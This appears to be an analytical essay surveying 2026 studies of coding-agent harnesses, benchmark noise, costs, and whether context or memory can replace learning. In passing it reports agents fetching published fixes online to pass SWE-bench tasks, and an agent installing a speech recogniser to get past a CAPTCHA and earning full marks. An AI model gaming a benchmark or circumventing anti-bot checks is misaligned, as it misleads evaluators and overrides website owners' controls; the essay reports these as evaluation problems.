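Single runs cannot explain all the large differences. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran every combination four times. The table shows average scores on 45 tasks from SWE-bench.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 5.0 |
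| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% | 32.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 11.7 |

The harness hardly changes the results of DeepSeek's model, but Kimi solves almost five times as many tasks in OpenCode as in Codex. DeepSeek's model beats MiniMax's by about 6 points in Codex but loses to it by 31 in OpenCode.

Some of these runs never reached a usable answer. On these tasks, Kimi in Codex finished properly about 18 percentage points less often than the averages for Kimi and for Codex would predict. Unfinished runs explain only part of Kimi's low scores in Codex, though. On ClawMark, a test of office work spread over several days, Kimi finished every run properly in Codex but scored 12 out of 100, compared with 70 in OpenCode. OpenAI develops Codex mainly for its own models, and none of the four models in the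 table is from OpenAI.

### Liu and Han's reruns

If an agent passes 20 of 45 tasks in one harness and 26 in another, a gap of 13 percentage points, the second harness may be better or the agent may just have been lucky. Rerunning each harness with nothing changed shows how much its score varies by chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) points out that most comparisons leave out this control. It cites an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which an unchanged agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by as much as 6 percentage points across ten reruns.

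Liu and Han tested seven models in three popular harnesses, which they left almost entirely unmodified. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, and its instructions and tool definitions take up about 800 tokens, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 16,600 for Claude Code. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which would take a programmer more than an hour each, and four models also attempted 447 others. For five of the models, the table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each passed, with every rerun listed.

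| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses scored within 1.5 points of each other, and that difference could be due to chance. With HY4-Preview, the harnesses were up to five tasks apart in the first run and tied in the second.

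The larger set of tasks let Liu and Han estimate how big the difference between harnesses could be, even where they didn't detect one. For each model and pair of harnesses, they calculated a 90% confidence interval for the difference. In eight of twelve cases, the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, the interval for the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent lay within 2 points of zero. So mini-SWE-agent, which has one tool, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Code, one of the most elaborate products on the market.

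The overall scores could hide differences on individual tasks, so Liu and Han also counted how many outcomes changed between runs. On the hard tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%.

If one harness unlocked abilities that another didn't, it should outperform the other on the same tasks when both are run again. Liu and Han checked this with two Qwen models and found 12 cases where, in both runs, exactly one of two harnesses solved the task. It was the same harness both times in only 5 of the 12. The sample is small, but it gives no sign of tasks that only one harness can solve.

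The reruns also show how easily a false result could have been published from a single run. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

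### The exceptions

Both large differences that Liu and Han found came from OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. When a model's response reaches its maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue and OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at this limit, and 33 of them failed.

The limit on response length probably does not explain all of OpenCode's deficit. Liu and Han reran the 73 tasks on which responses had hit the limit, twice with the original limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the higher limit, an increase that could be chance. That is six or seven more tasks per run, whereas OpenCode's deficit was 35 to 41.

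With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but under 2 points higher on the rest and about 3 points higher overall. The 14-point gap is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks, where one or two large gaps are likely to appear by chance, so the 8-to-9-point loss is better established.

Anthropic makes both Claude Code and Claude Opus 5.5, so this pairing was a good place to look for an advantage from the harness. Claude Code led by about 2 points on the larger set and had no lead on the hard tasks. Liu and Han also tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools, without the command line, and in a release from a year earlier. With Claude Opus 5, none of these changes moved the score by more than one task out of 45.

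### What the harness does to the bill

The harness had a clearer effect on cost, though the effect again depended on the model. With Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, an attempt cost $0.42 in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the other two harnesses. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and there was no reliable difference in how many tasks the model solved.

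A harness with a shorter prompt that adds less text per step can still cost more if it takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code starts from a prompt of about 17,000 tokens, adds about 1,300 per step and takes 104 steps on average. mini-SWE-agent starts from about 1,400 tokens and adds 1,040 per step, but takes 141 steps. The formula from the billing example gives a total of about 8.8 million tokens for Claude Code and 10.4 million for mini-SWE-agent.

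### Agents that looked up the repair

The real fix for a SWE-bench task is usually on GitHub, and agents could use the internet in Liu and Han's early runs. When Liu and Han checked 439 of those attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, they found that the agent had fetched the published fix in 312 (71%). Claude models did so in 4 of 445 attempts.

Agents passed 96% of the scored attempts in which they fetched the repair online, and 71% of those in which they never used the network. They may have looked up different tasks from the ones they solved alone, so the 25-point difference may overstate or understate the benefit of fetching the repair. But it is larger than most published harness gains. A comparison run online could favour whichever harness makes searching easiest, and a benchmark score from such a run is weak evidence of how well the model repairs software. Liu and Han discarded these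 results and reran everything offline.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR reached a similar conclusion with different tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Some readers had objected that METR underestimates models because it tests them in its own plain harnesses. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements.

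METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or repeatedly redrawing the results at random and recalculating the time horizon. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of these samples. METR compared Codex with Triframe, its more elaborate harness, in which one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. Neither result is statistically significant. They make a large advantage for the commercial harnesses unlikely but, unlike Liu and Han's bounds, don't rule out a moderate one.

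METR considered several possible problems with its test. Claude Code might have needed more than the 8 million tokens it got, but giving it four times as many barely changed the result. OpenAI also had a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, which might have done better in that harness. METR doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, which still leaves room for a considerable gain. METR's software for connecting the two harnesses was rough, and METR thought small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might help moderately.

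### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

If work on a harness reliably improves results, later releases should beat earlier ones. To test this, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, 2026) ran 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, with the same Qwen model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each.

Across releases, the share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend, and the best score came from one of the earliest releases. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest, while the starting prompt grew by 8% and the agent took 18% more turns. One release came a day after its predecessor and used 52% more tokens to solve the same share of tasks. It had passed all the project's automated checks, which test whether the harness runs, not how well the agent works.

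Some of the differences in score between releases are probably real, but much of the variation is noise. Ben Sghaier and colleagues treat the ups and downs as real effects of the harness because the two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of tasks. But if 12.3% of outcomes change in a rerun, an average over two runs of 50 tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the highest and lowest scores among 35 identical releases would typically differ by about 10 points by chance. The actual gap was 16 points. Each attempt was also limited to ten minutes, which may have hurt later releases that work for longer.

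The study shows that months of active development can leave the success rate unchanged, but it covered only one harness and one model. Qwen Code's developers may also have been working on things the benchmark doesn't measure, such as translated menus.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark of professional work by Sun and colleagues, directly compares models and harnesses. According to Liu and Han, scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. This suggests that the choice of model matters more than three times as much as the choice of harness.

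The ratio is only a rough guide. Most of the results are single runs, so some of the 4.9 points may be chance. The range across twelve models is also bound to be wider than the range across five, even if nothing else differs. And the result depends on which systems are tested. Li and colleagues tested newer models on 99 tasks from the same benchmark. Scores varied by 6 to 16 points across their four general harnesses when the model was held fixed, and by 8 to 15 points across their five models when the harness was held fixed, so harness and model mattered about equally in that study.

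### Why the results differ

Small samples account for some of the disagreement. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and one on 445 tasks detects a difference of 5 points 80% of the time. Comparing many harnesses on a few dozen tasks will therefore produce some large gaps by chance. Reporting the best score minus the worst adds to the problem, because that figure can never be negative. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, reports a median gap of 8.6 points between the best and worst of five harnesses, but some of that gap would appear even if all five were equally good.

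A harness can also score badly because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Sometimes the harness doesn't suit the task. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), every model did worse on tasks that called for written answers when it ran in Aider, a harness for editing code. The largest loss was 0.34 on a scale where the best agents scored about 0.96.

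The experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues probably exaggerates the gain for ordinary users because it limited agents to 50 steps and 4,096 output tokens per call. A harness that wastes fewer steps helps much more under such tight limits. Liu and Han's agents averaged 88 to 141 steps on hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the fullest of Zhang's harnesses, the three models solved 60.5% to 65.5% of the tasks, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, solved 63% to 68% of almost the whole benchmark in Liu and Han's three harnesses.

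Kimi K2.7 solved 49% of the tasks in OpenCode and 11% in Codex over four runs, a gap that none of this explains. This is a real interaction between model and harness, but it does not contradict Liu and Han, who never tested that combination. The only pairing that both studies tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode, gave nearly the same result, solving 22% of 45 tasks in *When Agents Fail* and 24% in Liu and Han's test. Liu and Han's three harnesses all worked reasonably well with all seven models, while *When Agents Fail* included combinations that did not work well.

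Stronger models may be less sensitive to such mismatches, but the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Better models' results varied much less from harness to harness by one measure of success, but not when only perfect answers counted.

If a coding agent already works properly, I expect switching to another popular harness to change its success rate by less than 5 percentage points. If the agent often stalls, crashes or sends malformed commands, a different harness could double its success rate or more. Switching takes little effort, but the fix is specific to one combination of model and harness, as on SciWorkBench. Switching to OpenCode fixed Kimi's problems but made Qwen3.8-27B worse.

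### Tests without a user

In nearly all these experiments the agent works alone, but programmers often use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking and correcting the work as it goes. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more "if you want", although no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its own four-step plan to the end, found that the result was poor and submitted it anyway. A user might have accepted the offer or questioned the plan. The tests may therefore miss much of what makes a commercial harness useful, such as showing its work clearly and asking the user questions at the right moment.

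Scores can also reward behaviour users would not want. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out automated visitors. In three harnesses, Astra stopped and asked the user to solve the CAPTCHA. Two of them ended the run there, and Astra scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically prompted it to continue. Astra then installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, got past it and earned full marks.

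## Do stronger models make elaborate harnesses unnecessary?

Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent repairs software about as well as Claude Code, perhaps because models have learned in training to do what harnesses once did for them. If so, much of engineers' work on harnesses is only temporarily useful. The evidence on bug repair mostly supports this view, but an elaborate harness can still help on longer and less familiar jobs, and it sometimes helps the strongest models most.

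### How models take over a harness's work

*The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) describes a cycle in which models learn to do what parts of the harness did for them, and engineers delete the parts that models no longer need.

He traces it through the agent loop. In October 2022 the loop existed only as ReAct, a prompting method in which a model reasons, acts and reads the result in turn. The following spring, AutoGPT used a loop to give models full autonomy, but they could not handle it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and nothing corrects mistakes, a 20-step job succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Code editors such as Cursor then went back to having a person direct the work. By February 2025 models were reliable enough to use the loop, and Claude Code returned it to them, with a command line, file access, and permission rules instead of a person approving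 every change.

Engineers kept the loop itself throughout, but they could remove some of the supervision around it because models had acquired the judgement to use it.

McAteer also says that agents improved noticeably around Christmas 2025. He quotes Lukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), who finds it hard to say why, because the harness, the post-training and the pre-trained models had all changed. A history like this can't show how much each change contributed.

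### A shrinking lead on bug repair

Hu and colleagues used the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard to compare harnesses across Claude models. The table shows how many more points the models scored with each of three fuller harnesses than with mini-SWE-agent. The leaderboard lists one of the three only as "Tools".

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
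| Added by OpenHands | 13.6 | 5.5 | – |
| Added by SWE-agent | 9.6 | 4.1 | – |
| Added by "Tools" | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a better model leaves fewer failures to fix. But OpenHands' gain also fell as a share of those failures, from 29% with the older Sonnet to 16% with the newer one. The share for "Tools" barely changed between the two Sonnets, from 22% to 21%, and was 17% with Opus. These are other teams' results, which may differ in more than the model and the harness.

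Hu and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max, a change of about ten tasks that could be chance. With DeepSeek's models, OpenCode's lead was small for the weakest, larger for the middle ones, and only 0.6 points for the strongest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a threshold of ability before it can use a complex harness, and that a strong model can solve many of the tasks without one.

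*TransHarness* (2026) points to another reason why strong models are hard to improve with a harness. A change to a harness fixes some failures and causes some new ones. If a model solves a share *s* of tasks, and the change fixes a fraction *r* of its failures and breaks a fraction *b* of its successes, the net gain is (1 − *s*)*r* − *sb*. If the change fixes 20% of failures and breaks 5% of successes, a model that solves half the tasks gains 7.5 points, but a successor that solves 90% loses 2.5.

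Fuller harnesses sometimes make strong models worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four 2026 models on 58 chains of coding requests, using mini-SWE-agent and three fuller harnesses, Codex, OpenHands and Pi. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 chains in mini-SWE-agent and 31 in Codex. Of the twelve comparisons, five showed a clear loss from the fuller harness and none showed a clear gain. However, each combination of model and harness had only one attempt per chain, and the drop for Opus 5.5 was in a rival company's harness.

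*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three harnesses and found that the choice of harness had almost no effect for two of them. Across its 642 tasks, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. A minimal harness did not always use fewer tokens, though. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi.

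### Which parts help with writing whole programs?

Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, the agent can run an existing program to see how it behaves and must write its own version from scratch. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. The result was similar on GitTaskBench, where agents use existing software projects to do practical jobs. OpenCode began to help at Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and at DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models.

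Hu and colleagues mention two possible explanations. Open-ended jobs may leave more for a harness to organise, and only a strong model can take advantage of it. Or developers may have trained their models heavily on bug repair and not yet on open-ended work. If the second is right, the advantage on ProgramBench may disappear too once developers train for such tasks.

To find out which parts of a harness matter, Hu and colleagues added five components to mini-SWE-agent and tested each on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. They tried two versions of the subagent component. The table gives the change in score, in points, where they report a figure.

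| Component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Subagents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| General subagents | Loss | Loss |
| A task list that the model keeps up to date | Small gain | Small gain |
| Written guides that the model loads when needed | Gain | Larger gain |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
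| Everything together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The full version, which Hu and colleagues call NanoHarness, achieves about four fifths of Claude Code's gain on the same tasks. Its gain is still smaller than the sum of the separate gains from file tools and task-specific subagents, which is 10.5 points for Qwen and 8.0 for DeepSeek. NanoHarness also includes the components that reduced performance on their own, and they did not test a version without those components.

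The general subagents follow the stages of a software project, such as analysing requirements and designing the architecture. The task-specific ones study how the original program behaves, compare its output with the copy's, and review the result before submission. Comparing the copy with the original is an excellent check in ProgramBench tasks, but most programmers have no finished original to compare with. The largest gain therefore comes partly from knowledge of this kind of task, which counts against the premise that harness gains are general.

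Context compression cut prompt tokens by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek. Some of that reduction came from the agents stopping sooner, since they also took 41% and 62% fewer steps, respectively. Hu and colleagues think the compression removed requirements and debugging details that the agents still needed.

Two examples, which Hu and colleagues picked as illustrations, show what the full harness changed. When the agent had to rebuild jq, a data-processing tool, in mini-SWE-agent, it ran the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. With the calendar program calcurse, the agent did more trial runs in NanoHarness, 45 instead of 3, and passed 75% of the tests instead of 62%. In both cases, the full harness improved the agent's judgement about how much to investigate before starting, and a developer could plausibly train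 a model to make that judgement itself.

All these tests ran the models with reasoning switched off. With it on, a model may need less help from the harness.

### Wide gaps on Terminal-Bench

The gap between harnesses doesn't shrink with each model generation on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Guo and colleagues analysed. It should shrink if strong models need less help.

| Model | Lowest harness | Highest harness | Gap in points |
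|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 49.6% | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 78.4% | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | 20.8 |

*How good is your harness?* analysed the same benchmark statistically and found that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model.

Some of that gain is probably specific to the benchmark. The highest score for Opus 4.6 came from Meta-Harness, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. According to *TransHarness*, Meta-Harness searches and evaluates on the same Terminal-Bench tasks. It lowered performance when *TransHarness* tested it on DeepSWE, a different coding benchmark.

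*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested this kind of automatic improvement on tasks that the search had not used. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Users whose work differs from the tasks used in the search should therefore expect much smaller gains than the leaderboard gaps suggest.

### GPT-4o in better harnesses

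The LessWrong dispute produced a direct test of latent ability, which is to put an old model in a better harness and compare it with a new model. Guo and colleagues collected published scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on two benchmarks, and the results on the two are quite different.

GPT-4o solved 23.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in SWE-agent, which uses an agent loop, and 38.8% in Agentless, which uses a fixed sequence of steps. Newer models score far higher even in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, solved 76.8% with it, and the best model of September 2026 solved 97.0%. Switching from SWE-agent to Agentless gained GPT-4o 15.6 points, less than a third of the 53.6-point gap between its SWE-agent score and Opus 4.5's score.

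WebArena provides much stronger evidence of latent ability. Agents carry out its 812 tasks on working copies of websites, such as shops and forums. In BrowserGym, a general-purpose harness, GPT-4o completed 31.4% of the tasks and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro completed 51.2%. GPT-4o reached 54.6% in a specialised harness called WebOperator, so changing the harness improved on its BrowserGym score slightly more than switching to Gemini 3 Pro did. Gemini 3 Pro reached 71.6% in a specialised harness of its own, so it also had plenty of ability that BrowserGym did not bring out.

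Other factors confound both comparisons. The WebArena systems differ in how much searching and retrying they allow, and some also differ in training data. SWE-bench Verified may favour newer models that saw some of the repairs in training, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated". SWE-agent and Agentless both date from 2024, so the 38.8% doesn't show what GPT-4o could do in a harness from 2026.

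A later harness might not suit an old model. *MemoHarness* (2026) tested six other models with a harness that an automatic search had developed using GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-4.1, the older of the OpenAI models, gained 3.8 points on Terminal-Bench, while GLM-5 gained 23.3. *MemoHarness* suggests that GPT-4.1 may have had less room to improve. Another possible explanation, based on Hu and colleagues' threshold, is that GPT-4.1 could not make good use of the harness. The test set appears to have had only 18 tasks, so 3.8 points would be less than one task.

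The old-model test is therefore better at proving latent ability than at ruling it out. GPT-4o's score of 54.6% shows that it could do web tasks it failed in BrowserGym, but a low score in a modern harness might only mean that the harness requires skills that developers train into newer models.

### Ramp's 13 models

The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, November 2026) examines results from Ramp, a business software company that ran coding agents both in harnesses built by the models' developers and in a generic harness with only a command line. The table shows the three models that lost most in the generic harness and the three that lost least. The intelligence index is a combined benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

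| Model | Intelligence index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across all 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose less. The index explains about 30% of the variation in losses. The *p*-value is 0.051, so a trend at least this strong would appear about one time in twenty if there were no real relationship.

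This only weakly supports the absorption claim. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. The two models that kept their scores best are both from Anthropic, and two of the three that lost most are from OpenAI. The pattern may therefore reflect how each company trains its models, or how good its own harness is, as much as how capable the models are.

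### Models tied to one harness

Training can also make a model more dependent on a harness. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open models that developers had trained further on recorded coding sessions. Most such public recordings come from OpenHands. The table shows SWE-bench Verified results for one of these models, which the company Nebius made from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B.

| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
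|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before the extra training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| After Nebius's training | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Gain in points | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

The trained model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. It still scores higher than the original model in every harness, so some of what it learned carries over, but its gain in mini-SWE-agent is only about a quarter of its gain in OpenHands. Anyone who saw only the OpenHands score would greatly overestimate how much the model had improved at repairing software in general.

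Thangarajah and colleagues say that the original models do not show this divergence. The original models' scores do vary by fewer points, but Qwen3-30B also loses almost half its score going from OpenCode to mini-SWE-agent, so the minimal harness is simply harder for models of this size. Thangarajah and colleagues also used published OpenHands scores for the Nebius model and its original instead of rerunning the tests.

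Another model's score fell even further, from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode. This drop reflects a compatibility fault more than a lack of skill, because OpenCode could not parse the format of the model's tool calls and so most attempts contained no usable action.

Training in several harnesses may reduce the problem. *Orchard* (2026) describes a model trained this way that scored between 45.0% and 64.3% in three harnesses, one of them new to it. However, Thangarajah and colleagues found that a model trained on varied formats scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code but 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model performs robustly across harnesses, and credits the varied tool formats in the training data.

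Sometimes a model does learn a skill that it can use in other harnesses. Thangarajah and colleagues suspected that their models lacked the planning structure that a familiar harness provides. They trained a model on 576 successful repairs made in Claude Code, each with a written plan, and it improved in harnesses it had not trained in. This is absorption in the strict sense, because planning moved from the harness into the model's weights.

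Li and colleagues cite a related experiment, Polar, which trained the same model by reinforcement learning inside different harnesses. The model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its developer's own harness, and 22.6 points in Codex, most likely because it had already learned to work in Qwen Code but not in Codex.

### Longer jobs and new uses for a harness

People who expect harnesses to last reply that each better model makes new jobs possible, and those jobs need new software. By McAteer's arithmetic about compounding errors, a model that gets 95% of steps right has even odds of finishing a job of about 13 steps if nothing corrects its mistakes. At 99%, the same odds allow about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 690. At the billing example's rate of 1,000 tokens a step, a job of 690 steps would use more than three times the capacity of a 200,000-token context window. The 95% model would almost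 always fail long before filling the window, but the 99.9% model needs compaction or notes to finish the job. Hu and colleagues' result shows that a harness can compress context badly.

Other parts of a harness exist for the people using it. A firm that limits which payments an agent can make wants software to enforce the limit, however good the model's judgement is. McAteer expects models to keep absorbing the parts that help them work, leaving a harness for human attention. Guo and colleagues also think that training models for agent work changes which tasks belong in the harness but doesn't remove the need for one.

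Hu and colleagues' results on ProgramBench fit this reply, since the newest models gained most from OpenCode there. The results would also fit slower absorption, in which developers haven't yet trained models on such work. Repeating the comparison with the next few generations of models would help to decide between the two explanations. If OpenCode's lead on ProgramBench shrinks as OpenHands' lead did on bug repair, slower absorption is the better explanation.

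## Can instructions, documents and memory stand in for learning on the job?

Even the best harness contains no knowledge of how a particular firm works. In his onboarding argument, Aschenbrenner treats this as a shortage of documents, which a firm could fix by supplying its files and history. Experiments from 2026 show that written guidance can help a lot when it contains something the model could not easily have found or guessed. They provide much weaker evidence that a model can build up such knowledge itself, as an employee does.

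### A monthly report with unwritten rules

Suppose a manager asks an agent to take over a monthly sales report that one employee has written for three years. The employee follows rules that nobody has written down. She leaves one distributor's bulk orders out of the growth figure, because they arrive every second month and distort it. She counts two towns as northern, although the database lists them in the east. If a region's sales fall by more than 10%, she phones its sales manager before sending the report, because the cause is often a late upload.

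A firm can supply this kind of knowledge in five ways:

- **Long context.** The harness loads all the old material at once. At 5,000 tokens each, 36 past reports come to 180,000 tokens.
- **Retrieval.** The agent searches the firm's files and loads only the passages that seem relevant.
- **Instruction files.** People write standing instructions for the agent, often in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Some harnesses load extra ones when the agent opens a folder they apply to, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026).
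- **Skills.** A skill is a folder with a written procedure and sometimes scripts or templates. The agent first sees only its name and description, and reads the rest if the skill seems to apply.
- **Memory notes.** The agent writes these itself for later sessions. As *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out, it then sees only what the memory system stored and retrieved, and never the original conversations.

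| Method | What the agent could learn about the report | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The layout and, by comparing reports with the database, the rule about the two towns | The phone call, which left no trace in the reports |
| Retrieval | The distributor rule, if an old email explains it | Any rule it has no reason to search for |
| Instruction file | Every rule that somebody writes down | Rules the employee follows without noticing |
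| Skill | The full procedure, with a script for the growth figure | What to do in a month when the procedure doesn't fit |
| Memory notes | Corrections the manager makes | The reason for a correction, if the note leaves it out |

### Patel's saxophone students

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued on his podcast's website in 2025 that written guidance cannot replace learning. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the results 5 out of 10. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but the models had stayed the same. Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

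Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play. However good the instructions become, no student learns to play. He therefore rejects the view that the AI systems of 2025 would transform the economy even if progress stopped. In that case, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear.

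The best evidence for a reply to Patel comes from his own essay. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions were good, but it lost this understanding of his taste when the session ended. A harness could save each draft with his rewrite and load the pairs in the next session. If a pair takes 400 tokens, a hundred pairs take 40,000, which fits easily in a current context window. The model would then learn from examples instead of instructions, so his saxophone comparison fits this method less well.

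Patel considered having the harness summarise past sessions, but thought summaries would be brittle outside programming. Even in programming, Claude Code often undid an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the summary omitted the reason for it. This is a good objection to summaries, but not to keeping the original examples.

In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody offers this as an easy feature. For most useful work, he thought the bottleneck was instead that models are often bad agents or get confused. But he agreed with Patel that massive white-collar automation was unlikely without further progress in AI. In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler blames Patel's limited experience with the tools. But if Patel's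 hundred hours were too few, most firms will have the same trouble.

### Can models learn from a document?

All five methods assume that a model can use new information once it is in the context. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of material. Experts invented some of the material, such as the laws of a fictional country, and altered existing facts or chose obscure ones for the rest. Each set contained everything needed to solve its tasks, and without the material a model solved under 1% of them. With it, ten leading models from late 2025 solved an average of 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

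In one task, a user wanted a drone to deliver hazardous goods urgently and asked for a command to bypass the safety checks. The context contained the drone software's manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly replied that the command did not exist, but its alternative plan left out the airspace clearance that the manual requires and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and a model must meet all of them to pass. If it met each one independently 92% of the time, it would pass only about 25% of tasks. A manager who noticed one wrong detail in a sales report could easily correct it.

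Dou and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55% of its failed answers and misapplied something in 62%, with some answers containing both errors. Stronger models ignored less of the context but misapplied it about as often. Scores fell as the input grew longer. They were lowest, at 11.8% on average, when models had to work out a rule from data or reason inside a simulation. This suggests that an agent may struggle to infer a colleague's rules from 36 old reports.

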